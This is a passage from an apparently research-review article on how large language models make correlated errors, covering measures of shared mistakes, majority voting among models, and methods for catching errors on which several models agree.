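| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Four options | 87% | Answers from models that missed a question |
| Ding | Four options | 50–71% | Questions both models missed |
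| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Helm | Four options | 60% | Questions both models missed |
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Hugging Face | Mostly ten options | 42% | Questions both models missed |
| Churilov | Package names | 22% | Names that at least one of two models invented |
| *We Have a Package for You!* | Package names | 19% | Names that at least one of 16 models invented |
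| Tan and colleagues | Short written answers | 9.6% | One model's self-consistent errors |

Suppose one model misses 300 of 1,000 questions and another misses 150. They both miss 100 and give the same wrong answer to 50 of those. These 50 shared errors are 50% of the questions both models missed, 17% of the first model's errors, and 14% of the questions at least one model missed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the last kind of denominator. If we count only questions where the second model repeats its wrong answer every time, and there are 30 of these among the 50, the share of the first model's errors falls from 17% to 10%.

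Tan and colleagues used this last kind of count. Ding's percentages would also fall if they were calculated over all of one model's errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions both missed, or 71%. GPT-4.1's usual accuracy suggests that it missed about 24 of the 46 questions in that comparison. If so, Claude chose the same wrong option for only about 42% of GPT-4.1's errors.

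The type of answer explains another part of the difference. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 such questions about features of writing systems, and all four got 172 of them wrong, or 5.7%. If their errors had been independent and equally common, each model would have needed to be wrong 49% of the time to produce that many. The models clearly tended to miss the same questions, but the matching wrong answers add no further evidence. Wrong answers to open questions are far less likely to match by chance, as with the hundred possible answers in the earlier table.

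Two models can make the same mistake only on a question they both get wrong, so harder questions create more opportunities for shared mistakes. A stronger model will often correctly answer easy trivia that a weaker one gets wrong, but both fail more often on graduate-level science questions.

For someone checking one chatbot's answers against another's, the most useful figure is usually the share of all the first chatbot's errors that the second repeats, because the comparison would miss those errors. For studying how alike two models are, it is better to measure how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

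### Common text and tempting answers

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, which could give them the same false beliefs and habits of guessing. The best evidence comes from the invented questions. Zhou and colleagues found that the original versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well on these as the versions trained to follow instructions, so instruction tuning can't be the main cause. Most models from before ChatGPT scored close to chance, including one with 20 billion parameters. The researchers therefore suspect that the cause is the text used in pretraining, but they couldn't test this because many companies don't publish theirs. The older models may simply have been bad at multiple-choice questions.

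Churilov suggests that if tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, models from several companies may mistake that name for the official one and so produce the same invented package name. Models may also apply a naming pattern too widely. Four of the 104 names have the form that the Ember web framework uses for modules inside its main package, and all five models treated them as packages that users could install separately.

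The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same company share many more errors than other pairs, as they should if common text were the whole explanation. Being from the same company raised the matching rate by 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest overlaps in invented package names, at 0.18, and models of the same family were not clearly more alike in the numerical estimates. Companies may share so much public text that choosing another company changes little, while differences in later training can lead even closely related models to make different errors.

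A tempting wrong option can give any two models a high matching rate. Suppose 80% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two. Two models chosen at random from this group would match 66% of the time, more than the average on Helm. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* therefore compares each pair's matches with how often other models choose the same wrong answer to that question. This shows whether the two models are especially alike or the question is misleading. Either way, a user who relies on their agreement gets the same wrong answer.

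### Training on other models' output

Developers sometimes train a model on another model's answers, which could pass on its errors. Goel and colleagues found indirect evidence of this when they trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. After training on the true answers, the larger model still missed some questions that the smaller one had answered correctly. When trained on the smaller model's answers instead, it got 42% of those questions right. It had apparently picked up some of the smaller model's knowledge, and could presumably pick up mistakes in the same way.

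Training on another model's output might explain some of the unusually similar pairs. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had by far the highest overlap in invented package names, at 0.34, with 344 names in common. Churilov can't tell whether this comes from related training data or similar naming habits, and doesn't claim that either company copied the other. Training on another model's output is a plausible cause of shared errors, but there is little direct evidence of how many it causes.

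### Preferred answer letters

On multiple-choice tests, two models may also give the same answer because both tend to choose the same letter when they don't know the answer. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested a related effect by giving 24 models the same 500 questions four times, with the options moved one place each time. If models miss the same questions because they lack the same knowledge, they should still miss those questions together after the options move.

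Apart from differences in overall ability, the strongest pattern in the results followed the letter of the right answer rather than the question itself. Much of this pattern came from Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that answered A 81% of the time when the options were in their original order, and so appeared to know the questions whose right answer was A. The pattern became much weaker when Ali left this model out.

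Ali then counted a question as right only if a model answered it correctly with the right answer in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed preference for certain letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing this test on a given question. Only a marginal pattern remained, and it depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

The test measured which questions models missed, not whether their wrong answers matched. But Ding's comparison of wrong answers accounted for letter preferences, and matches were still more common than those preferences would produce. Letter preference is therefore probably a minor cause of shared errors in larger models, and it can't explain invented package names.

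### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, models that know the right answer all appear to make the same mistake. This can make independent models look very similar, and the effect grows with their accuracy. Suppose 3% of the questions on a four-option test have the wrong option marked as correct. Two models make independent errors and choose at random among the wrong options when they err:

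| True accuracy of both models | Joint errors per 1,000 questions, according to the key | Joint errors with matching answers | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 178 | 36% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 65 | 50% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 31 | 89% | 0.35 |

With a perfect answer key, the matching rate would be 33% and CAPA would be 0 in every row. For the most accurate pair of models, about 27 of the 28 matching "errors" are right answers that the key lists as wrong.

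Wrong answer keys could therefore explain part of the finding that more accurate models share more errors. They probably explain little of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, because many of the models they tested got about half of the questions right or fewer, and the effect is small at that accuracy. The effect could be much larger in tests of current models, which get most questions right on many of the same benchmarks.

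Human judgements can cause a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared their ratings with the researchers' own. For a typical pair of models, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. But both models were compared with the same human rating, so any mistake in that rating counts as a shared error. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', this alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 between the measured errors of two independent models.

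Audits suggest that wrong answer keys are a real but usually secondary cause of shared mistakes. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. In the Dutch word puzzles, the researchers reviewed the 532 recurring wrong answers and found only three that they should have accepted.

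The package data needed a larger correction. An earlier version of Churilov's study relied on out-of-date lists of packages and counted 139 names that all five models had apparently invented. A check against the live registries removed 35 of these, or a quarter. In 26 cases the code had been correct, because the name used to load a package can differ from the name used to install it.

Test makers can find faulty questions by looking for those on which many models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Ding found one science question whose key was B, but all four models in the comparison chose D. The Colombian researchers examined the ten questions that the fewest models got right. One contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", two depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous and another concerned a disputed legal doctrine. At least half of these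 questions were therefore poor evidence that the models shared a false belief.

The models do seem to have been wrong on others of the ten questions. On two questions the right choice was "both" or "none" of the other options, and all 15 models missed them, apparently because of a bias toward specific answers. When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, test makers can check that question first, but they need a source other than the models to decide whether the key is wrong.

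## Majority votes among models

Someone who gets conflicting answers from several chatbots can go with the majority. The classic argument for doing so is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The theorem assumes that errors are independent, but chatbots' errors are not.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Condorcet jury theorem applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's original assumptions: all voters are equally accurate, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they vote independently, and each chooses exactly one answer. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to have a right majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is less likely to have a right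 majority.

| Voters | Majority right, each voter 70% accurate | Majority right, each voter 40% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% |

Adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members can change the result only if the majority was ahead by one vote. Two right votes then correct a wrong majority, and two wrong votes overturn a right one. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the correction is more than twice as likely as the reverse.

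Even accurate, independent advisers often disagree. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that when 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisers dissent in 61% of them. So if a group of fairly accurate models almost never splits, and neither easy questions nor differences in accuracy explain why, the models' errors are probably related.

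When voters are independent and equally accurate, the chance that the majority is right depends on its margin, not on the total number of votes. If each voter is right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time, the same as two voters who agree. Nine such voters who all agree are right 99.95% of the time.

Voting works better on questions with more than two possible answers, because the right answer only has to be the most common one. Suppose five independent models are each right 40% of the time. With two possible answers, their majority is right 32% of the time. With many possible answers, if the models' wrong answers never match, the most common answer is right 71% of the time, with ties broken at random.

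### The effective number of votes

When errors are correlated, extra voters add less information. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows this with the variance of the share of votes that are right. For k voters with accuracy p and an average error correlation of ρ, the variance is:

p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For n independent voters, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent votes with the same variance:

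n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces this correction to work by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992. The effective number of voters can't exceed 1/ρ, however many join.

| Average correlation | 3 voters | 9 voters | 100 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
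| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The formula also applies to repeated attempts by one model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes.

### Nine models worth two votes

The last row of the table uses a correlation measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

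The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. A simulation that kept each model's error rates but made the errors independent predicted about 94%. Choosing one model per company didn't help. The seven remaining models were equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes, and the three most similar pairs of models in the full group all came from different companies.

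All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, it would have been right almost 100% of the time. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one model disagreed. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these, so they must have split between different wrong answers on the other 22. Checking for disagreement would therefore have flagged fewer than half of the pairs that every model got wrong.

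These figures may not apply to factual questions. The models judged how sentences relate, which requires no recall of facts, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed, and at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. Some of the models' shared errors may also come from using the labels differently than the annotators did. On the pairs that all nine models missed, about half of the confusions were wrong choices of "contradiction".

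But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. On the 179 clearer pairs, the models were still worth only 2.67 votes. They were worth 1.99 on RewardBench, a test with a fixed answer key in which a model picks the better of two responses. Kohli estimated that differences in difficulty explained just 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the annotators disagreed, though, so the estimate would miss questions that are hard for models but easy for people.

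### The joint-failure ceiling

The effective number of votes summarises how pairs of models err, but the result of a vote depends on the whole group. Chen uses two imaginary groups of three models to prove that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models in a group are wrong on the same question. In both groups, each model is wrong on half of the questions and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, so every pairwise correlation is zero.

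| Share of questions | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | All three right | All three wrong |
| 25% | Only model 1 right | Only model 1 wrong |
| 25% | Only model 2 right | Only model 2 wrong |
| 25% | Only model 3 right | Only model 3 wrong |
| **Joint failure** | 0% | 25% |
| **Majority right, with two possible answers** | 25% | 75% |

Both groups have three effective votes, but the majority is right 25% of the time in Group A and 75% of the time in Group B. At least one model in Group A is always right, but usually only one is, so the others outvote it.

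As explained earlier, no method that selects one of the models' answers can have an accuracy above 1 minus the joint-failure rate. This ceiling applies to votes and to *routers*, which choose a model for each question, but not to methods that write a new answer.

On the mathematics set mentioned earlier, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems, and the best single model scored 83.6%. A perfect selector, which would choose a correct answer whenever any model gave one, could therefore have gained 11.2 percentage points over that model. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on only 2.1% of problems. The observed rate is uncertain because it is based on 17 shared failures, and Chen gives a range of 3.0% to 8.1%.

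Real selectors perform well below a perfect one. Chen built four routers for 15 models and tested them on an easier mix of questions, where the best model scored about 92% and a perfect selector would have scored about 97%. One router, GPT-5-mini with a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall. The other three did not reliably beat that model either. The wording of a question is apparently little help in predicting which model will get it right.

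### Why answer options make joint failure rare

Among 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. When 18 models had to answer without seeing the options, they all failed on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%).

Guessing is probably why all the models are wrong together less often when questions come with answer options. If 18 models know nothing about a four-option question and guess independently, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will be right, though the answers don't show which one. Without options, a guess is rarely right. The options can also help a model recognise an answer it couldn't produce, or rule out the alternatives. Models that took both versions averaged 66% accuracy with options and 51% without.

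The size of the change is uncertain. A smaller group is more likely to fail jointly, so some of the rise may come from testing 18 models instead of 52. Marking written answers also requires judgement, and Chen used a panel of five models to do it. The joint-failure rate rose to 24.1% when all five had to accept an answer and fell to 3.8% when one was enough. People usually ask chatbots questions without giving answer options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models fail jointly in ordinary use.

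### Consensus compared with trained graders

The strongest evidence for consensus comes from a comparison with *reward models*, which developers train to grade solutions. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B wrote to each problem. For the consensus method, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem without seeing the 12 solutions. The method then chose the solution whose answer matched the largest number of their answers. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each method chose a right answer.

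| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 answers | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Best of four trained graders | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 32.3 |
| Consensus of other models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Perfect choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

Consensus needed no training, and it matched or beat every grader on all four sets. Its leads over the best grader on MATH-500 and GPQA could be due to chance, and each AIME set has only 30 problems. It also had the advantage of drawing on three more large models that solved the problems themselves, while the graders only read finished solutions. A user with access to several chatbots has the same advantage.

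Errors were also less correlated between different models (0.47) than between repeated answers from one model (0.68). By the formula, four different models are worth 1.7 independent votes, and four samples from one model are worth 1.3. This small difference understates the value of consensus on open-ended questions, because the formula measures how often models fail together, not whether they give the same wrong answer. AIME questions have a thousand possible answers, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree.

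To separate the effects of variety and ability, Liu compared groups with the same average accuracy. On AIME 2024, groups of four different models were right 12.5 percentage points more often than groups of four samples from one model. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, groups of two to four models showed little or no gain. Agreement between one model's samples on AIME 2024 predicted whether the chosen answer was right better than agreement between different models did, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 higher. Asking different models can therefore improve answers without making disagreement a more reliable sign of error.

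### Unanimous errors that remained

In a separate test, Liu had all four models answer each question once and looked at the cases where they all agreed:

| Questions | Vote right on all questions | Share with unanimous answers | Unanimous answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48% | 70.2% |

On MATH-500, about two of 425 unanimous answers were wrong, although an appendix to the paper counts none. On GPQA, six of 26 were marked wrong against the answer key. Liu examined all six and found that the marking software had rejected two right answers because of their format, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4". Counting those two as right, 85% of the unanimous GPQA answers were right.

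Liu attributes the other four to conventions or habits that the models share. In one case, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the key's answer was the same quantity per gram, so they were arguably right but in the wrong unit. In another, they linked an absorption line to hydrogen, its most familiar source, but the key's answer was the cold gas between stars. They also made the same modelling assumption about a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. In the last case, they identified a chemical product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

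The MMLU-Pro result needs more caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 85% on this exam in Chen's tests, yet a vote that included it scored only 46% here. Weaker models can lower a vote's score, but such a large gap suggests that the set-up marked many right answers as wrong. In that case, some of the unanimous answers counted as errors were right, and the true figure is higher than 70.2%.

Liu also derived a formula for how often a group is unanimously wrong. It uses the models' average accuracy a, their error correlation ρ, and the share t of wrong answers that go to the most tempting one. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that all M models give the same wrong answer is:

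tᴹ × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1

If four models are each 70% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, all four are wrong on 9.3% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. If 60% of wrong answers are the most tempting one, all four give that same wrong answer on 1.2% of questions.

To calculate joint failure from a pairwise correlation, this formula has to assume a particular spread of difficulty across questions. The assumption seems reasonable for four models. A version that allows several tempting answers predicted a rate of 3.0% on GPQA, matching the measured rate, and 15.5% on MMLU-Pro, where the measured rate was 14.3%. Chen's results suggest that such predictions get worse as groups grow. The statistical model fitted to pairwise correlations was accurate for two models, but for 67 models its joint-failure rate was too low by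 a factor of about 2.5.

### Learning which answer to trust

An ordinary vote counts every model equally, even if one is usually better. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a small neural network to choose among answers from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. The network used the similarity between the answers, each model's confidence and past accuracy, and scores for the quality of the reasoning. Across four sets of questions, it was right an average of 60.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote.

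The network also helped with popular falsehoods, a kind of shared error that ordinary voting can't correct. On TruthfulQA questions where a model could give a noncommittal answer, the majority chose a plausible false answer 36.4% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the network.

Simpler weighting has worked less well. Kohli weighted each model's vote by its accuracy, which raised the result on sentence pairs only from 72.0% to 72.2%. These weights were the same for every question, whereas Kallem's network could also use the content of the answers. In a related method, removing the features that compared answers by meaning lowered accuracy by 5.1 points.

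The result still needs confirmation. All three models were small and are now old. The network needed thousands of questions with known answers, so it may do worse on unfamiliar topics or after a model changes. The paper also gives an example in which most models repeated a vaccine myth while two resisted it, which is impossible with three models.

### When a vote beats the best model

In most direct comparisons, a simple vote did no better than the group's best member, or only marginally better:

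| Source | Task | Models voting | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Small to Large* | Medical questions | 12 | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli | Choosing the better response | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| *SLMJury* | Judging whether answers are right | 3 | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Liu | Writing code | 4 | 90.9% | 93.3% |
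| Kallem | Four question sets | 3 | 52.2% | 55.6% |

The vote on Colombian law also lost to the best model. Some of these comparisons even gave voting an advantage by selecting the group of models in hindsight. The figure from *SLMJury* (2026) is for the best of ten possible juries. *From Small to Large* (2026) also searched for the best possible committee, and found a group of four that scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost of the best model.

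A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model when the models differ in accuracy, even if their errors are independent. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two that are right 70% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. The majority is right 87% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the stronger one when it is right. The majority beats the best model only if the other two models' odds of being right, multiplied together, exceed the best model's odds. Here the best model's odds are 9 to 1, so two equally accurate partners would each need odds better than 3 to 1, or more than 75% accuracy. Correlated errors usually raise that threshold.

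This helps explain why Chen found that votes among three models scored an average of 10 percentage points below the best of the three on MMLU-Pro. In a second test, Chen used models of similar accuracy and compared votes among three of them with votes among three samples from the best one. The mixed groups scored 2.7 points higher on average. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

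In the fact-checking experiments of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Choosing models by how differently they behave seems to work better than choosing them by company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compared groups of models chosen this way with other groups of similar ability. The more diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, though the reduction was only 0.2 per 100 questions on TruthfulQA and 0.9 on MMLU-Pro.

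A majority vote is most likely to beat the best single model when the models are about equally accurate, tend to fail on different questions, and give different answers when they are wrong. Wrong answers are more likely to differ on open-ended questions, but all the models can still get a hard question wrong. If one model is clearly more accurate than the rest, it is usually better to use its answer alone.

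Identifying the best model requires questions with known answers, which most users don't have. A majority vote usually beats a model picked at random. The nine models in Kohli's main test averaged 67.5%, and their majority vote scored 72.0%. On the medical questions, voting came within 0.3 points of the best model without anyone needing to know which model that was, but asking all twelve models cost 10.2 times as much.

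## Finding errors on which models agree

When every answer matches, votes, semantic entropy and comparisons between models can't reveal an error. Finding one requires further information, such as the answer to a related question, the reasons a model gives, its internal states or an outside document.

### Asking about the opposite claim

When two models accept the same claim, Gorbett and colleagues test their agreement without an answer key by also asking each model about the claim's *complement*, a second claim that is true exactly when the first is false. For example, the complement of "61 is larger than 72" is "61 is smaller than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because both have accepted the false one, whichever it is.

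Gorbett and colleagues call the share of pairs on which this happens the *consistency floor*, because the true rate of shared errors can't be lower. The table shows what someone could conclude from different verdicts without knowing the order of the numbers.

| Model 1 accepts | Model 2 accepts | Conclusion without an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | The models share an error |
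| Both claims | "Larger" only | Model 1 is wrong once, and model 2 may share the error |
| "Larger" only | "Larger" only | No visible error |
| "Smaller" only | "Smaller" only | No visible error |

The models share an error in the first three rows, but the check proves it only in the first.

In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the check confirms six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. This gives one yes and one no, as correct answers would, so the check finds no contradiction in that model's answers.

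No other analysis of the same verdicts can raise the minimum rate of shared error, because if both models accept only "larger", their verdicts would be the same whether "larger" was true or false. For the same reason, the only guaranteed maximum is the share of pairs on which both models accept at least one claim in common. If they do so on 90 of the 100 pairs, the rate of shared error could be anywhere from 6% to 90%.

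The check also requires that exactly one claim in each pair be true. If both are true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

### Results on 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They took each model's verdict from the probability it assigned to "yes". They also trained probes to predict from a model's internal states whether a claim is true.

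On the four datasets that had complements, the floor certified 71% to 98% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their yes-or-no answers. Much of this came from the models' tendency to say yes, since a model that accepts almost everything often contradicts itself. With the cut-off adjusted so that the models accepted claims only as often as the probes did, the floor certified 30% to 78%.

For the probes, the figure ranged from 5% to 77%. It was lowest on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where both probes reversed the pair in 73% of their shared errors. The researchers had trained these probes on both claims of each pair, which probably taught them to be consistent even when they were wrong. The check is therefore weakest on systems that rarely contradict themselves. A chatbot that has wrongly learned that Caerleon became a World Heritage Site in 2000 will probably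 also reject the claim that it didn't.

Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but did little to reduce the share of false claims that both probes accepted. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, while the share of false claims accepted by both fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

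This can happen because how often two models err together depends on their accuracy as well as on how correlated their errors are. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% of them when the correlation is 0.36 and 8.2% when it is 0.26. But if the less correlated models each accept 23% of false claims, both accept 9.9% of them.

Accuracy differed between the two groups in the study. Two families had only one model each, and these less accurate models could appear only in cross-family pairs. Even without them, the reduction was no more than about one percentage point. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is much more informative than knowing which families its models come from.

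The models in these tests gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first. Models that reason before answering may contradict themselves less often, which would lower the error floor.

### Looking inside the models

The floor includes only some of the shared errors. To look for the rest, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' internal states to pick out false claims among those that both probes classified as true. With the better type of probe, the detector's AUROC was 0.82 on new claims from a dataset used in training. Between 31% and 48% of the tenth of claims it ranked most suspect were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random.

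On datasets absent from its training, the detector's AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, depending on the type of probe. It did worse than guessing in 67 of 428 combinations of models and dataset, and its lowest AUROC was 0.11. Someone who used it on an unfamiliar topic without first testing it on that topic could end up reviewing mostly true claims.

A detector that used only the better model's internal states scored about 0.01 higher than the joint detector, so using both models' states was unnecessary. Probes trained only to separate true claims from false ones did better than either detector, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the same claims. Shared errors therefore don't seem to produce a signal that can be found only by examining two models together.

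A second model's internal states helped Tan and colleagues find the first model's errors, but their second model rarely made the same ones. Here both models had already accepted the false claim, so the second had less information to add.

A simpler score uses only how close the less certain of the two probes came to rejecting the claim. It had an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe. It needed no examples of shared errors, but training the probes still required claims with known answers.

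### Unanimous medical answers

A model can also look for evidence against its own answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice medical questions. The paper describes the answers as a consensus among eight candidates, but all eight votes came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, sampled at temperature 0.7. Repeat experiments with two other models of the same size also took all their votes from a single model. The wrong unanimous answers are therefore self-consistent errors, not errors that different models share.

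| Question set | Questions with a unanimous first vote | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

Models agreed unanimously less often on MedXpertQA's expert-level questions than on MedQA, and their unanimous answers were much less reliable. A user who had learned to trust unanimous answers on MedQA would be badly misled on MedXpertQA.

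The counter-evidence test has three steps:

1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence against its unanimous answer.
2. A search program retrieves up to eight documents from a medical collection.
3. The model answers eight more times with these documents in the prompt. The instructions tell it to re-examine the answer, but to change it only if the evidence justifies doing so.

Across the three easier question sets, the new majority answer differed from 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Wrong answers changed more often, but most of them stayed the same.

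On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. The test overturned 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones, but because right answers were more common, this came to about 14 wrong answers and 27 right ones. Replacing every overturned answer would therefore have made the system less accurate. An overturned answer is more useful as a warning, since about a third of the overturned answers were wrong, compared with 12% of the rest.

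Models sometimes give up a right answer just because someone questions it, so Wang and colleagues ran three control tests on the MedQA answers:

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong answers overturned | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge the answer | Counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Challenge the answer | None | 0% | 0% |
| Challenge the answer | Unrelated | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | Counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

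The content of the documents evidently caused most of the changes, since asking Qwen3-8B to reconsider without giving it anything new to read changed no majority answer. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers much more readily. It abandoned 54.2% of wrong answers on one question set but also up to 28.3% of right ones, so the same result can mean different things for different models.

One question described a patient who developed pneumonia a week after entering hospital with a stroke. All eight of the model's answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. When the model looked for evidence against this answer, it searched for infections caught in hospital. With the retrieved documents in the prompt, all eight new answers correctly named *Staphylococcus aureus*. The original question had mentioned the hospital stay, but the first eight answers didn't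 take it into account.

Wang and colleagues also compared the explanations given for matching answers, measuring how far the concluding sentences of the eight explanations implied each other. Low agreement by this measure was a weak sign of error, with an AUROC of 0.59 on MedQA and 0.61 on MMLU-Pro medicine. The comparison is poorly suited to detecting errors like the one in the pneumonia case, where all eight explanations relied on the same mistaken assumption. Combining the comparison with the counter-evidence test raised the AUROC to 0.69 on both sets.

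The researchers used the combined score to decide which unanimous answers to give and which to refer to a clinician. They set the cut-off using questions with known answers so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 15% of the answers given would be wrong. On MedQA, the system then gave 55% of its unanimous answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong.

A 15% limit is fairly easy to meet when only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong to begin with. With a stricter limit of 10% and more questions for setting the cut-off, the system could give only 22% of its unanimous answers, and 6.5% of those it gave were wrong. The test also took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of 72 seconds for the original answers.

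### Web search as an outside check

Models can agree on an outdated fact because their training text predates the change. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts of this kind, such as which club a footballer plays for. They gave seven model set-ups the same ten search results for each question. Search raised accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points, much more than any of the checks above did.

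The models still made errors when the right page was available. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, GPT-5.6 Luna searched once, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes and cited an old article on PayPal's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

Models often rely on the short extracts that a search engine displays. In the controlled test, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Harder questions might account for some of that gap, but giving models the page directly also helped. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in the prompt. Qwen3 8B still made 8 errors on 49 claims, down from 16, so some models fail to use evidence even when it is in the prompt.

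These failures tended to recur on the same questions. For seven of nine types of failure, questions that Luna had failed with its own search tool had 1.8 to 6.5 times the usual odds of failure in the controlled test. Two chatbots can therefore agree on an outdated answer even when both have access to the correction.

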